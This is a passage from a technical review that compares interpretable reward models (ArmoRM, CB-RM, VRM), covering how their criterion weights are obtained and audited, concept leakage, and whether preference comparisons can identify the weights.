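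A bigger problem is that Laguna and colleagues generated the overall preferences, which are supposed to determine the weights, as a linear combination of the ten criterion labels. A weighted sum of the ten criteria therefore fits almost by construction, and the experiment cannot test whether those criteria are enough to explain what people prefer. If the combination used the same coefficients for every prompt, the correct gate would also ignore the prompt.

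### Choosing which labels to buy

Ten labels per comparison are expensive when people provide them. CB-RM therefore starts with a small set of labels and repeatedly chooses more, a procedure known as active learning. In each round it ranks the missing labels, where a label is one criterion for one pair of responses, acquires the highest-ranking ones and trains again. The team compared four ways of ranking them:

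- at random
- by the variance of the predicted difference on the criterion
- by how much the criterion affects the reward, plus a small amount for variance
- by expected information gain, which estimates how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the model

Expected information gain works by comparing several plausible versions of the model. Suppose that one version gives a 90% chance that the first response is safer and another gives 10%. Their average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each version alone has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is what the label should teach. If both versions predict 50%, the gain is zero: they agree that the pair is a toss-up, and a label would not show which version is right. (The formula in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, which would select the least informative labels. The accompanying description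 suggests that this is a misprint.)

Laguna and colleagues ran each method five times on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. Accuracy on the criteria rose fastest with expected information gain and second fastest with influence on the reward. Variance alone made little difference, probably because high variance can come from an ambiguous pair as well as from a gap in the model's knowledge.

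All four methods predicted overall preferences with comparable accuracy, even though some had better criteria than others. This matters more for an auditor than the saving on labels, because it means that good preference predictions are no evidence that the criteria measure what their names suggest. Someone has to test the criteria separately.

### CB-RM's objections to ArmoRM

Laguna and colleagues raise several objections to ArmoRM, and most of them are sound. One is that ArmoRM has repeated criteria, such as the two for helpfulness. If near-copies receive weights of 0.3 and 0.1 in one training run and 0.1 and 0.3 in another, nothing important has changed, but an auditor who looks at only one of the two will think it has. Wang and colleagues had a reason to keep them separate, since the raters differed, but the weights are still hard to interpret. CB-RM only partly avoids this problem,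 because correctness, truthfulness and honesty overlap a good deal.

The annotation is also uneven. ArmoRM learned safety from 30,000 examples and UltraFeedback's criteria from 240,000. Different datasets also cover different kinds of prompts, so a criterion can pick up the quirks of its dataset. CB-RM avoids this by having a single judge, GPT-4o, label every comparison on all ten criteria, though any bias in GPT-4o then affects all ten.

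Another objection is possible data leakage. ArmoRM's frozen layers had already learned from preference data, so its criterion scores may draw on information about which responses people chose. Laguna and colleagues picked Llama 2 because Meta released it before UltraFeedback existed. When they used the newer Llama 3 instead, its hidden states already correlated strongly with the criteria, and further labels helped little. They see this as a sign of leakage, but the experiment does not rule out that Llama 3 is simply a better model that represents these qualities more clearly.

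For an auditor, the most worrying objection is that nobody had checked the criteria. Wang and colleagues' paper reports how well the combined reward picks the preferred response, but not how well each criterion predicts its own ratings. Such a check might have explained the odd weight on code complexity. Laguna and colleagues also object that ArmoRM assumes access to all criterion labels. This seems less fair, because ArmoRM's regression was designed to work with missing labels.

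### VRM: weights and features as hidden variables

Variational reward modeling (VRM) treats the weights as hidden in the judge's mind, so the model has to infer them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *VRM* that people first decide from the prompt which objectives matter and then examine how well the response meets them. Their model, built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, therefore infers weights w from the prompt alone and features z from the prompt and response together.

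The weights follow a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. The network outputs one positive parameter per criterion, and each criterion's average weight is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. Parameters of 7 and 3 give average weights of 0.7 and 0.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.14, while parameters of 70 and 30 give the same averages with a standard deviation of about 0.05. In principle, an auditor could use the parameters to see how uncertain the weights are for each prompt. The features follow a Gaussian distribution, as CB-RM's criterion scores do.

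Training maximizes a quantity known as the evidence lower bound. For one comparison it is

E[log σ(r(w,z_chosen) − r(w,z_rejected))] − KL(w) − KL(z_chosen) − KL(z_rejected)

The expectation is the Bradley-Terry term averaged over weights and features drawn from the inferred distributions, though in practice VRM uses one draw. Each KL term penalizes an inferred distribution for differing from a default chosen beforehand, so moving the weights away from the default helps only if it improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

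VRM's network learns its reward function r(w,z), which makes VRM harder to classify as a varying-coefficient model. VRM has K weights and J features, K need not equal J, and training does not give the features names, so a weight may have no named criterion score to multiply. Liu and colleagues mention coherence, fluency and relevance as examples of what the features might capture. The learned function could also ignore the weights. Unless r(w,z) is a weighted sum, an auditor cannot infer from a weight of 0.7 on honesty how much more reward a more honest answer would get.

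### What VRM's weight supervision records

Liu and colleagues add a second loss to tie the weights to named criteria. UltraFeedback includes ratings of every response for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They take the preferred response's ratings, standardize each criterion to a common scale, and apply a softmax to turn the ratings into values that sum to one. The second loss pulls the model's weights for that prompt towards these values. They justify this by arguing that the preferred response's scores "implicitly contain the expert's preference weights".

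A small example with invented scores and two criteria shows the difficulty. The same response wins two comparisons on the same prompt, against different opponents:

| Standardized scores | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Rejected response, comparison A | 1.5 | −2.0 |
| Rejected response, comparison B | −1.0 | 0.5 |

In comparison A the responses are equally helpful, so if these two criteria explain the choice, safety decided it. In comparison B they are equally safe, so helpfulness decided it. VRM's target is the same in both cases because it depends only on how well the preferred response scores on each criterion. The softmax of its scores, 1.5 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The target therefore gives helpfulness more weight in comparison A, even though safety decided the choice.

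Prediction accuracy may not reveal the mistake. If the reward were a weighted sum with these weights, it would still pick the right response in comparison A, because the two responses differ only in safety. The error would show up when one response is more helpful and the other is safer. If each leads by 1.5 points, the helpful response gains 1.10 from its lead and the safer one gains 0.40, so the reward picks the helpful response even for a judge who would always choose the safer one.

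The target can also be systematically wrong if the standardization covers the whole dataset. Nearly every answer to an algebra question is safe, so the winning answers to these questions will have above-average safety scores, and the target will raise the weight on safety where safety hardly matters. On dangerous prompts, even the winning answers may be less safe than average, which would lower the weight. This is the reverse of Liu and colleagues' own example, in which safety should count more on prompts that could lead to harm.

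The winner's scores carry some information about what the judge values, since a judge who cares about safety will tend to choose safe responses. But they also depend on how well responses to that prompt score in general. The difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores would be a better starting point, and would distinguish comparison A from comparison B. It still wouldn't show what mattered when the winner is better on both criteria.

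Liu and colleagues got similar accuracy with three different losses for the supervision, but changing the loss only changes how the model is trained toward its targets and does not correct errors in them. Accuracy hardly dropped when they removed the supervision altogether, and they describe its main benefit as interpretability. The supervision gives VRM's weights their names, so errors in the targets can make those names wrong. VRM's good benchmark results, including higher accuracy than a standard reward model on RewardBench, do not show whether an auditor can trust the names.

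### Other ways to obtain the weights

Some newer systems give the gate different inputs. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) uses a small network to compute one positive weight per criterion from the types of criteria that apply to a prompt and the scores a judge gave the candidate responses. These weights improved accuracy over equal weights in nine of ten settings, while the benchmark's official importance weights did worse than equal weights in four. All candidates share one set of weights, so the ranking within a group cannot be circular. But adding a candidate can change the weights and reverse the order of two existing candidates, which cannot happen when the gate's only input is the prompt.

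*AllotNet* (2026) models moral judgements about distributing humanitarian aid. Its gate mixes several interpretable lists of weights based on recorded facts about the context. The aim is to avoid averaging many cultures into a rule that none of them holds. The paper describes ArmoRM's design as the closest to its own. A gate with a few recorded inputs is easier to examine than one that takes free text, but it can respond only to facts that someone chose to record.

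Language models can also write the weights. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) has a model draft yes-or-no criteria for each prompt and assign 3 to critical ones, 2 to important ones and 1 to minor ones. *RubricRM* (2026) judges generated images. It produces criteria, weights and scores for each case, and its training compares the scores with a reference on every criterion. The weights in both systems have a plain-language meaning from the start, but the criteria change from case to case, so an auditor cannot follow one weight across prompts.

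*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026; not the ArmoRM team) takes the opposite approach, learning the criteria from comparisons and naming them afterwards. The team trained a softmax gate together with several unnamed linear scores, called experts. With ordinary training, the gate gave all experts almost equal weight on every prompt, and the experts behaved much alike. The team then added penalties to encourage the gate to use only a few experts per prompt, to balance the use of experts overall, and to encourage the experts to disagree with one another.

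On questions from Reddit, among the prompts that gave an expert its highest weights, the share from that expert's main subject category, such as cooking or fiction, rose from 61% to 85%. Training used no category labels. Accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%. The weights became much easier to read, but knowing that an expert matters for cooking questions doesn't show what it rewards in an answer.

In a later paper, *Beyond Routing Weights*, the same team (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by applying the penalties to contributions, which combine an expert's weight with the difference between its two scores. They describe each expert from the response pairs where its contribution is largest. This yields descriptions of qualities, such as correcting false premises instead of accepting them. On one dataset, though, three of the 20 experts received exactly the same description, so criteria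 can repeat even when nobody has added duplicates.

### The three models side by side

| | ArmoRM | CB-RM | VRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Llama-3 8B reward model, frozen | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3-4B |
| Named criteria | 19, from eight datasets | 10, for every comparison | 4, attached to the weights only |
| Scores for a response | One number per criterion | A Gaussian per criterion | Gaussian features without names |
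| What fixes the criteria's meaning | Ratings by people and AI | GPT-4o's verdict on each criterion | The preferred response's ratings, through the weights |
| Form of the weights | Positive, sum to one; verbosity can turn negative after the correction | Any size and sign | Dirichlet: non-negative, sum to one |
| What fixes the weights | Comparisons | Comparisons generated from the criterion labels | Comparisons, a default distribution and the preferred response's ratings |
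| How the reward is computed | Weighted sum | Weighted sum | Learned function of weights and features |
| Order of training | Criteria, then gate | Together | Together |
| Main risk for an auditor | Names may not hold outside their own dataset | Preferences can distort the criteria | Weights may show what winners are good at |

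## What it means for a criterion to be active

Saying that safety is active in a score can mean three things. Safety may have a large weight on that prompt. It may contribute a lot to the difference between two responses' scores. Or the reward may depend on it, so that a safer or less safe response would have scored differently. The gate outputs only the weight, but an auditor usually wants to know the contribution or the effect.

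### Weight, contribution and effect

The weights for the hazardous cleaning question are 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety. Suppose both responses now recommend the same safe product, so each scores 0.9 on safety. One also explains how to use it and scores 0.8 on helpfulness, while the other scores 0.5. Safety contributes 0.7 × 0 = 0 to the difference between their total scores and helpfulness contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so helpfulness decides the comparison even though its weight is less than half of safety's.

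Safety still affects the score. If the more helpful response dropped a warning and its safety score fell from 0.9 to 0.7, its reward would fall by 0.14 and it would lose by 0.05.

A criterion can also make the largest contribution without being necessary for the verdict. Suppose that helpfulness contributes 0.30 to one response's lead, correctness 0.25 and safety −0.10, for a total lead of 0.45. The response would still lead by 0.15 without helpfulness, or by 0.20 without correctness. An auditor who removed one criterion at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, although removing both helpfulness and correctness would reverse the verdict.

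The effect of rewriting a response is harder to predict than the formula alone would indicate. Raising the safety score by 0.1 adds 0.07 to the reward if the other scores stay the same, but rewriting the response changes those too. A new warning might raise safety by 0.2 and lower helpfulness by 0.1, for a net gain of 0.11. However large the weight, a safer response may gain nothing if the safety score depends on the wrong features of the text.

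The average size of each criterion's contribution over many comparisons is more informative than its average weight. If two responses typically differ by 0.02 in safety, a safety weight of 0.7 gives a typical contribution of only 0.014. A helpfulness weight of 0.3 with typical differences of 0.2 gives 0.06. Differences in safety are probably often small, because most answers to everyday questions are about equally safe.

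### Scales and duplicates

Weights are comparable only if the criterion scores share a scale. Multiplying every safety score by 10 and dividing the safety weight by 10 leaves safety's contributions and all rewards unchanged, but makes safety appear to matter a tenth as much.

Criteria with equal weights can affect the reward by different amounts even when their ratings are rescaled to the same range. Wang and colleagues rescaled all of ArmoRM's ratings to lie between 0 and 1, but the code on their download page converts a HelpSteer score back to the original 0-to-4 rating by multiplying by 5 and subtracting 0.5. The worst and best HelpSteer ratings are therefore 0.1 and 0.9 on the new scale, while unsafe and safe are 0 and 1. With equal weights, going from unsafe to safe changes the reward 25% more than going from the worst to the best helpfulness rating.

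Regression also compresses the scores for criteria that are hard to predict. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the spread of the predictions equals the spread of the ratings times the correlation between the two. If the predictions for honesty correlate with the ratings at 0.5, the honesty scores vary half as much as the ratings, and the gate needs to give honesty twice the weight to make up for the smaller spread.

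To make weights comparable, an auditor can multiply each one by the typical difference in that criterion's scores between two responses to the same prompt. This matters even for a plain average, as in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*. Its five criteria have equal weights, but if responses differed six times as much on one criterion as on another, the first would move the reward six times as much.

Duplicated criteria cause a different distortion by splitting one weight among them. Four of ArmoRM's 19 criteria rate the response as a whole: UltraFeedback's overall score, the Prometheus score and two ratings from the company Argilla. If the gate gave each 0.07, overall quality would have a combined weight of 0.28. A list of the three largest weights, like the one on the download page, could still omit all four and put code complexity first with 0.199.

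Adding up the weights of near-copies corrects this if their scores agree closely. Adding up their contributions to a particular comparison works even if their scores differ. Near-copies also affect where training starts. A gate that weights all 19 criteria equally gives overall quality 4/19 of the weight, about 21%, and safety 1/19, about 5%. The choice of datasets determines these starting proportions, though training can change them.

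### ArmoRM's hidden verbosity weight

Because of ArmoRM's verbosity correction, the gate's output for verbosity is not the weight that verbosity receives. Collecting everything in Wang and colleagues' formula that multiplies the raw verbosity score gives the total weight:

w_verbosity = g_verbosity − Σ_k g_k λ_k

The gate's outputs g_k add up to one, so the sum on the right is a weighted average of the correction factors λ_k. When that average exceeds the gate's output for verbosity, the total weight is negative and longer answers lose reward.

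Suppose there are three criteria, and the gate outputs 0.60 for helpfulness, 0.35 for correctness and 0.05 for verbosity. Suppose also that λ is 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.2 for correctness and zero for verbosity. The average of λ, weighted by the gate's outputs, is 0.60 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.25, so the total weight on verbosity is 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.20.

Now compare two responses that are equally helpful and correct, one of which scores 0.5 higher on verbosity. The wordier one loses by 0.10, and there are two exact ways to divide up that loss:

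| Criterion | Contribution, raw scores | Contribution, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0 | −0.090 |
| Correctness | 0 | −0.035 |
| Verbosity | −0.100 | +0.025 |
| Total | −0.100 | −0.100 |

In the corrected scores, most of the loss comes from helpfulness, even though the responses are equally helpful, and verbosity appears as a small advantage. An auditor should use the raw scores with the combined weights, which the code on the download page also calculates.

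The gate's output for verbosity may have no direct effect. Wang and colleagues write that they adjust each criterion. If that includes verbosity, its λ has to be 1, because only subtracting the whole score removes its correlation with itself. The corrected verbosity score is then always zero, so a gate output of 0.30 for verbosity would only leave less weight for the other criteria.

The length penalty also changes with the prompt, for reasons that may be unrelated to length. In the example, moving weight from correctness to helpfulness increases the penalty because helpfulness has the larger λ. A strong penalty on a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the judges wanted short answers to it.

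The architecture diagram in Wang and colleagues' conference paper shows a negative weight, −0.2 for verbosity, next to 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for correctness. Those numbers must be schematic, because the last two add up to 1.4. The correction changes only the weight on verbosity, so the other weights cannot add up to more than one.

### When a score carries more than its name

The criterion scores have so far measured what their names suggest, but research on concept bottleneck models, the family to which CB-RM belongs, gives reasons to doubt that they always will. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. Training can cause the tumour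 grade score to include information about spread, because this improves the recommendations. A doctor who then corrects the grade also unknowingly changes the information about spread.

This is called leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines its main form with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks if its predicted score carries more information about the final answer than the concept's true value does. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

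Parisini and colleagues illustrate leakage with a model that learns two yes-or-no concepts and predicts whether at least one is present. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the other, the answer has an uncertainty of 0.81 bits, and knowing the first concept removes 0.31 bits. A score for the first concept that removes more than 0.31 bits must also contain information about the second. When they weighted errors on the concepts a hundredth as much as errors on the answer in their experiment, the scores for the first concept looked more like the answer than like the concept.

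A concept score can be accurate and still encode information about something else. If any score above 0.5 counts as "present", 0.75 and 0.95 are equally correct when the concept is present, so the difference between them can encode that other information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", because the team helps to predict "male". Similarly, a reward model's safety score could partly reflect how polished the writing is if judges like polish and no criterion covers it.

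In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues measured how much information leaks in this way. They used a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as beak shape and wing colour. When they predicted the species from the concepts that human annotators had marked in each photograph, the best classifier got 37.5% right. They then trained an image model to predict only the concepts, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to its concept scores. This classifier got 72% right.

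To find the source of the extra information, the team switched to a network that computes each score from one small patch of the photograph. Species accuracy fell to 43% with patches 33 pixels wide and to 16% with patches 9 pixels wide, so most of the extra information had come from outside the patch. When they trained the 33-pixel model to predict the species as well as the concepts, species accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%. CB-RM's joint training on criteria and preferences creates a similar incentive.

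This happened partly because the usual version of the dataset gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels. A model that recognizes the species can therefore predict every concept correctly without detecting each one in the photograph. With these labels, the patch-based model often used the bird's head to predict concepts about its body, wings and tail. It did so less often with labels for individual photographs.

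A judge's overall impression could cause a similar problem in a reward model. GPT-4o supplied the labels for all ten of Laguna and colleagues' criteria. If it tended to favour the better response on every criterion, one general impression could predict all ten labels, much as the species predicts all the concepts, and CB-RM's accuracy on the criteria would still look good.

Labels can also be wrong. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, found that mislabelled concepts can cut a model's performance by up to 25%. They cite a study that found wrong labels on 12% of the animal images in one widely used test set, and they expect concept labels to be worse.

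Some of the extra accuracy in the bird experiment may be legitimate. A single annotator marked each photograph, so the labels are noisy, and a score can express degrees that a yes-or-no label misses. *In Defense of Information Leakage* also points out that forcing a model to predict from its concepts alone can make it much less accurate. But an auditor who attributes a decision to "safety" needs to know whether safety produced the score.

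### Testing what a score responds to

Saralajew and colleagues also measured the effect of blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes. In the patch-based model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the concept's score fell by 0.44 on average. They repeated the test on a concept embedding model, which passes a list of numbers per concept to its final classifier. Its displayed scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034, barely more than when the team blurred a random area, yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases.

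An auditor could do the same with text by deleting the warning from a response and checking whether its safety score falls more than it does after deleting an unrelated sentence of the same length. With ArmoRM, the auditor would need to use the raw scores, because a lower verbosity score raises the corrected scores wherever λ is positive and could mask the fall.

Low measured leakage is not enough to show that a criterion is active either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four kinds of concept model, and the one with almost no leakage predicted its answer from the image instead of from its concepts. VRM could have the same problem, because its learned reward function could ignore the named weights.

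### Looking inside ArmoRM

The criterion scores themselves come out of 32 layers of a language model. Nadaf found that an exact split of Skywork's score did not identify what drives it. The same study also covered ArmoRM and used about 695 pairs of responses per model from RewardBench: 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

In ArmoRM, as in Skywork, Nadaf compared each component's share of the score (attribution) with the effect of swapping its activity between the two responses (patching). The rank correlation across the 64 components averaged −0.027 in ArmoRM and −0.256 in Skywork, so a large share did not indicate a large effect in either model.

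On Skywork's helpfulness pair, a component in the last layer accounted for the largest share of the reward, 5.6 points, but patching it changed almost nothing. Patching a component in the first layer moved the reward by 30 points. Nadaf's explanation is that later components can replace one another, while everything depends on the early ones.

Each of these averages covers only three pairs, because the patching test used one pair each for helpfulness, safety and correctness. In ArmoRM, the individual correlations were −0.28 for helpfulness, 0.13 for correctness and 0.08 for safety. The result is a good reason not to treat attribution as proof of cause, but it is a poor estimate of how often the two differ.

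Nadaf also compared the ten components with the largest shares across the four categories of pairs. Any two categories had at least nine of the ten in common in Skywork, and six to eight in ArmoRM. This might suggest that ArmoRM uses partly separate components for each criterion, and Nadaf links the difference to ArmoRM's multi-objective design.

That interpretation is doubtful. ArmoRM's layers stayed frozen while it learned the 19 criteria, so learning them cannot have created separate mechanisms inside those layers. The categories also describe the test pairs and do not correspond to ArmoRM's 19 outputs. Repeating the analysis on the original black-box model, which has the same layers but only one output, would show how much of the difference comes from the criteria.

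The study does not test the gate directly. For ArmoRM, Nadaf measured shares and effects along the plain average of the 19 criterion directions, which leaves the gate out. Patching between two responses could not have changed the gate's output anyway, because the gate's input is the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which the model computes before it processes the response. Both responses follow the same prompt, so the swapped states are identical.

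### A direct test of the gate

An auditor could test directly whether the gate affects a verdict by keeping the criterion scores of two responses fixed, replacing the gate's weights with those from another prompt, and checking whether the verdict changes. In the original cleaning example, weights from a harmless prompt would make the dangerous recipe beat the warning, so the choice of weights decided that comparison. Of the two equally safe responses, the more helpful one wins under either set of weights, so the gate did not affect the verdict.

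Rewording the prompt can change the criterion scores as well as the gate's weights. To separate the two effects, the auditor would have to give the gate the new wording while keeping the old scores, then do the reverse. It also matters which verdicts change. Moving weight to safety should favour responses that independent judges consider safer. If it doesn't, the gate affects the score but the safety criterion is mislabelled.

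In the closest published experiment, reported in their conference paper, Wang and colleagues replaced the gate with one set of learned weights for all prompts. ArmoRM's score on RewardBench fell from 89.0 to 84.9, and its accuracy on the benchmark's difficult chat comparisons fell from 76.8% to 62.3%. Varying the weights clearly changes many verdicts, mostly for the better. Accuracy on safety fell only two points, from 92.2% to 90.2%, although safety was Wang and colleagues' own example of why weights should vary.

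This comparison cannot show that the 19 criteria are named correctly, since shuffling their names would not change accuracy. A useful control would train the same gate on 19 random directions in the hidden state. If that produced a similar gain, little of the improvement would come from the named criteria.

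## When preference data determine the weights

A gate can predict preferences accurately and still display misleading weights, because quite different weights may predict the same preferences. The weights are identifiable if only one setting of them fits the distribution that generates the comparisons. If they are not identifiable, even unlimited comparisons of the same kind will not determine them.

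### With known criterion scores

In the simplest case, the criterion scores are fixed in advance and judges follow the Bradley-Terry model. For two responses to a prompt x, let d be the list of differences between their criterion scores, with one entry per criterion. A judge prefers the first response with probability

p = σ(w(x)·d)

where w(x)·d multiplies each weight by its difference and adds up the results. The logistic function never takes the same value twice, so p corresponds to a single value of the weighted sum, the log-odds:

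w(x)·d = log(p / (1 − p))

Unlimited judgements of one pair would reveal p exactly, so each pair of responses supplies one linear equation for the K weights. Now suppose that two lists of weights, w and v, satisfy every equation. Subtracting gives (w − v)·d = 0 for every pair. If the differences vary in every direction, this is true only when w = v, and the comparisons determine the weights. (They do so exactly if the judges are as noisy as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, and up to a common factor otherwise.)

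Statisticians express the condition with the matrix E[dd′ | x], whose entry for criteria j and k is the average of d_j times d_k over pairs of responses to x. For any list of numbers h,

h′ E[dd′ | x] h = E[(h·d)² | x]

The right-hand side is zero only if h·d is zero for every pair. The matrix is positive definite if this happens only when h is zero, so no combination of criteria ties on every pair. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Missing Coefficients* that this condition is sufficient in a model that infers how much a person cares about each of 16 to 29 reward scores. Their model uses one list of weights per person for all prompts. A gate needs the condition to hold at every prompt, which is much stricter.

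UltraFeedback, for example, has four responses per prompt. They form six pairs but only three independent lists of score differences, because the difference between the second and third responses follows from their differences with the first. Each independent list gives one equation for the weights, and three equations cannot determine CB-RM's ten weights or ArmoRM's 19. Collecting more votes on the same four responses would not add any equations. Shen and colleagues prove that comparisons carry no direct information about directions in which the observed differences do not vary. A gate makes up for the missing equations by treating similar prompts alike, so the weights it displays for one prompt come partly from other prompts and partly from the gate's design.

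### Terms that cancel or absorb

A term that depends only on the prompt cancels from every comparison, which can leave a weight undetermined. Suppose one criterion were "the request is legitimate", which scores only the prompt. Both responses would always tie on it, so the gate could give it any weight without changing the model's predictions.

A learned correction causes a more serious problem, because the data may not determine the weights. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, studies sports results in which each team has its own merit and other variables also affect who wins. Home-field advantage can be estimated from such data because the same two teams may meet at either ground, but the effect of a fixed attribute such as a team's budget cannot. For example, a merit of 2.0 with no budget effect predicts the same results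 as a merit of 1.5 plus a budget effect of 0.5. To separate the effects in general, Yan requires the columns of data for the merits and for the other variables to be linearly independent.

A reward model runs into the budget problem if it adds an unrestricted score u(x,y) to its weighted sum of criteria. A change in u can offset any change in the weights, so the criteria keep their meaning, but the comparisons no longer determine how much each one counts.

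### Criteria that move together

Suppose that helpfulness and correctness always differ by the same amount, so that a response ahead by 0.5 on one is ahead by 0.5 on the other. Two models give the criteria weights of (0.7, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7). Both put the remaining 0.2 on safety, where the responses tie, and both multiply the reward difference by 5. The predictions are

σ(5 × (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5)) = σ(2) = 0.88

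σ(5 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5)) = σ(2) = 0.88

The comparisons determine the sum of the two weights, 0.8, but not the individual weights. In the notation above, h = (1, −1) gives h·d = 0 for every pair.

How the weight is divided between helpfulness and correctness matters when a response is better on one and worse on the other. Suppose a new response is 0.5 more helpful but 0.5 less correct than its rival. A model with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.1 on correctness gives the new response a 0.82 probability of being preferred, while a model with those weights swapped gives it 0.18. A policy in training may well produce such responses, for instance convincing answers with a hidden mistake, even if the preference data contained none.

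Weights are hard to determine when criteria are strongly correlated, as real ones can be. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes the dataset of that name, reports a correlation of 0.943 between ratings of correctness and helpfulness. In the original HelpSteer, which supplied both criteria to ArmoRM, the correlation was 0.853. When two ratings are equally variable, as these nearly are, and have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their sum is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times the variance of their difference, or about 34 times for HelpSteer2 and 13 times for HelpSteer. The weights are identifiable in principle, because the two ratings sometimes differ, but only a small part of the variation helps to tell them apart. These correlations cover responses to all prompts, and could be higher or lower between responses to the same prompt.

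When there are many criteria, assuming that only a few matter can reduce how much variation the data need. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (2026) makes this assumption for rankings with more explanatory variables than comparisons, where the usual condition must fail. If at most three of 19 criteria have non-zero weights, two candidate lists of weights can disagree on at most six criteria, so the differences in criterion scores only need to vary independently within every group of six. Even this weaker condition would fail if helpfulness and correctness always moved together. ArmoRM's gate does not satisfy the assumption, since a softmax gives every criterion a non-zero weight.

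### Criteria learned from the same comparisons

If the criterion scores also come from the comparisons, the ambiguity is much greater. Take any invertible K × K matrix A and replace

w(x) by A′w(x) and c(x,y) by A⁻¹c(x,y)

The reward becomes w′AA⁻¹c = w′c, which is what it was before. No comparison can tell the two versions apart.

For example, suppose that the weights on helpfulness and safety range from (0.7, 0.3) on harmless prompts to (0.3, 0.7) on hazardous ones. Define two new criteria:

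P = 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety

Q = 0.3 × helpfulness + 0.7 × safety

On the harmless prompts the reward is P, so the new weights are (1, 0), and on the hazardous prompts they are (0, 1). The two versions of the model give each response the same reward as each other, even though one appears to balance two qualities on every prompt and the other appears to switch between two standards.

Both versions have non-negative weights that sum to one, so that constraint does not distinguish them. But if the gate's weights vary enough across prompts, the constraint requires every row of A to sum to one. This rules out doubling all the weights while halving all the scores, rescaling a single criterion, or reversing a criterion's sign. The constraint would also rule out P and Q if the gate put all the weight on helpfulness for some prompt, because expressing pure helpfulness through P and Q requires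 weights of 1.75 and −0.75.

Other replacements remain possible no matter how widely the weights vary. The criteria can be swapped, or they can be mixed as long as the numbers in each row of A are non-negative and sum to one. With rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), a prompt for which only helpfulness counted gets weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the helpfulness score is replaced by 4/3 × helpfulness − 1/3 × safety. This new score can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so limiting scores to that range would rule out the mixture if some response is fully helpful and completely unsafe.

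For models built like ArmoRM, whether preference data determine the weights is a known mathematical problem. At each prompt, ArmoRM multiplies the hidden state by a weighted combination of 19 fixed directions. Comparisons could at best reveal the combined direction for every prompt, and the table of combined directions would still have to be split into weights and fixed directions. When the weights are non-negative and sum to one, this split is called simplex-structured matrix factorization. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) notes that it is unique only under additional requirements, whereas a split into two entirely non-negative tables can be unique without them.

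A common requirement is to choose the fixed directions that enclose the data most tightly, and the gate's weights must then be spread widely enough. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) describes a strict condition, separability, which here would mean that every criterion receives all the weight on at least one prompt, and a weaker one called "sufficiently scattered". The method in *Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (Abdolali and Gillis, 2020) often works under a still weaker condition. With three criteria, the possible weights form a triangle, and each side contains the prompts on which one criterion has no weight. The method needs only two prompts on each side to locate that side. A softmax never reaches exactly zero, so a gate like ArmoRM's could satisfy this condition only approximately.

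Even if the split is unique, the comparisons don't determine the order of the criteria or which one to call "safety". The names have to come from outside labels, as ArmoRM's do. The penalties in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* also favour one split over others, by making each unnamed expert specialize in a few kinds of prompts, but someone still has to find out what each expert rewards.

All these uniqueness results assume one matrix A for all prompts. A more flexible network, whose criterion scores also depend on the prompt, could use a different A for each prompt. The gate could then output equal weights for every prompt while the network multiplied each criterion score by K × w_k(x). The reward would be the same, but the weights would look as if context did not matter.

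### What VRM's accuracy can certify

In VRM, only the supervision loss ties each weight to its name. Without that loss, the four weights could be reordered if the reward function used them in the new order. If the default distribution treats all four alike, all 24 orders are equally good.

When Liu and colleagues removed the supervision, accuracy hardly changed. They also varied its strength over a ten-thousandfold range. As the supervision got stronger, accuracy on the training data barely changed and accuracy on held-out data rose only slightly. In reinforcement learning, the supervision made training somewhat steadier, but the policy performed almost as well without it.

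They take this as a sign that VRM can discover high-level factors to some extent without supervision. That may be so, but the accuracy figures cannot establish it, because we would expect the same figures if many settings of the weights predict the same choices. The ablation compares accuracy, not the weights, so it does not prove that the weights with and without supervision differ. It does show that if they did differ, accuracy would hardly have revealed it. Similarly, in Laguna and colleagues' labelling experiment, better and worse criteria predicted overall preferences about equally well.

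### Scale and noise

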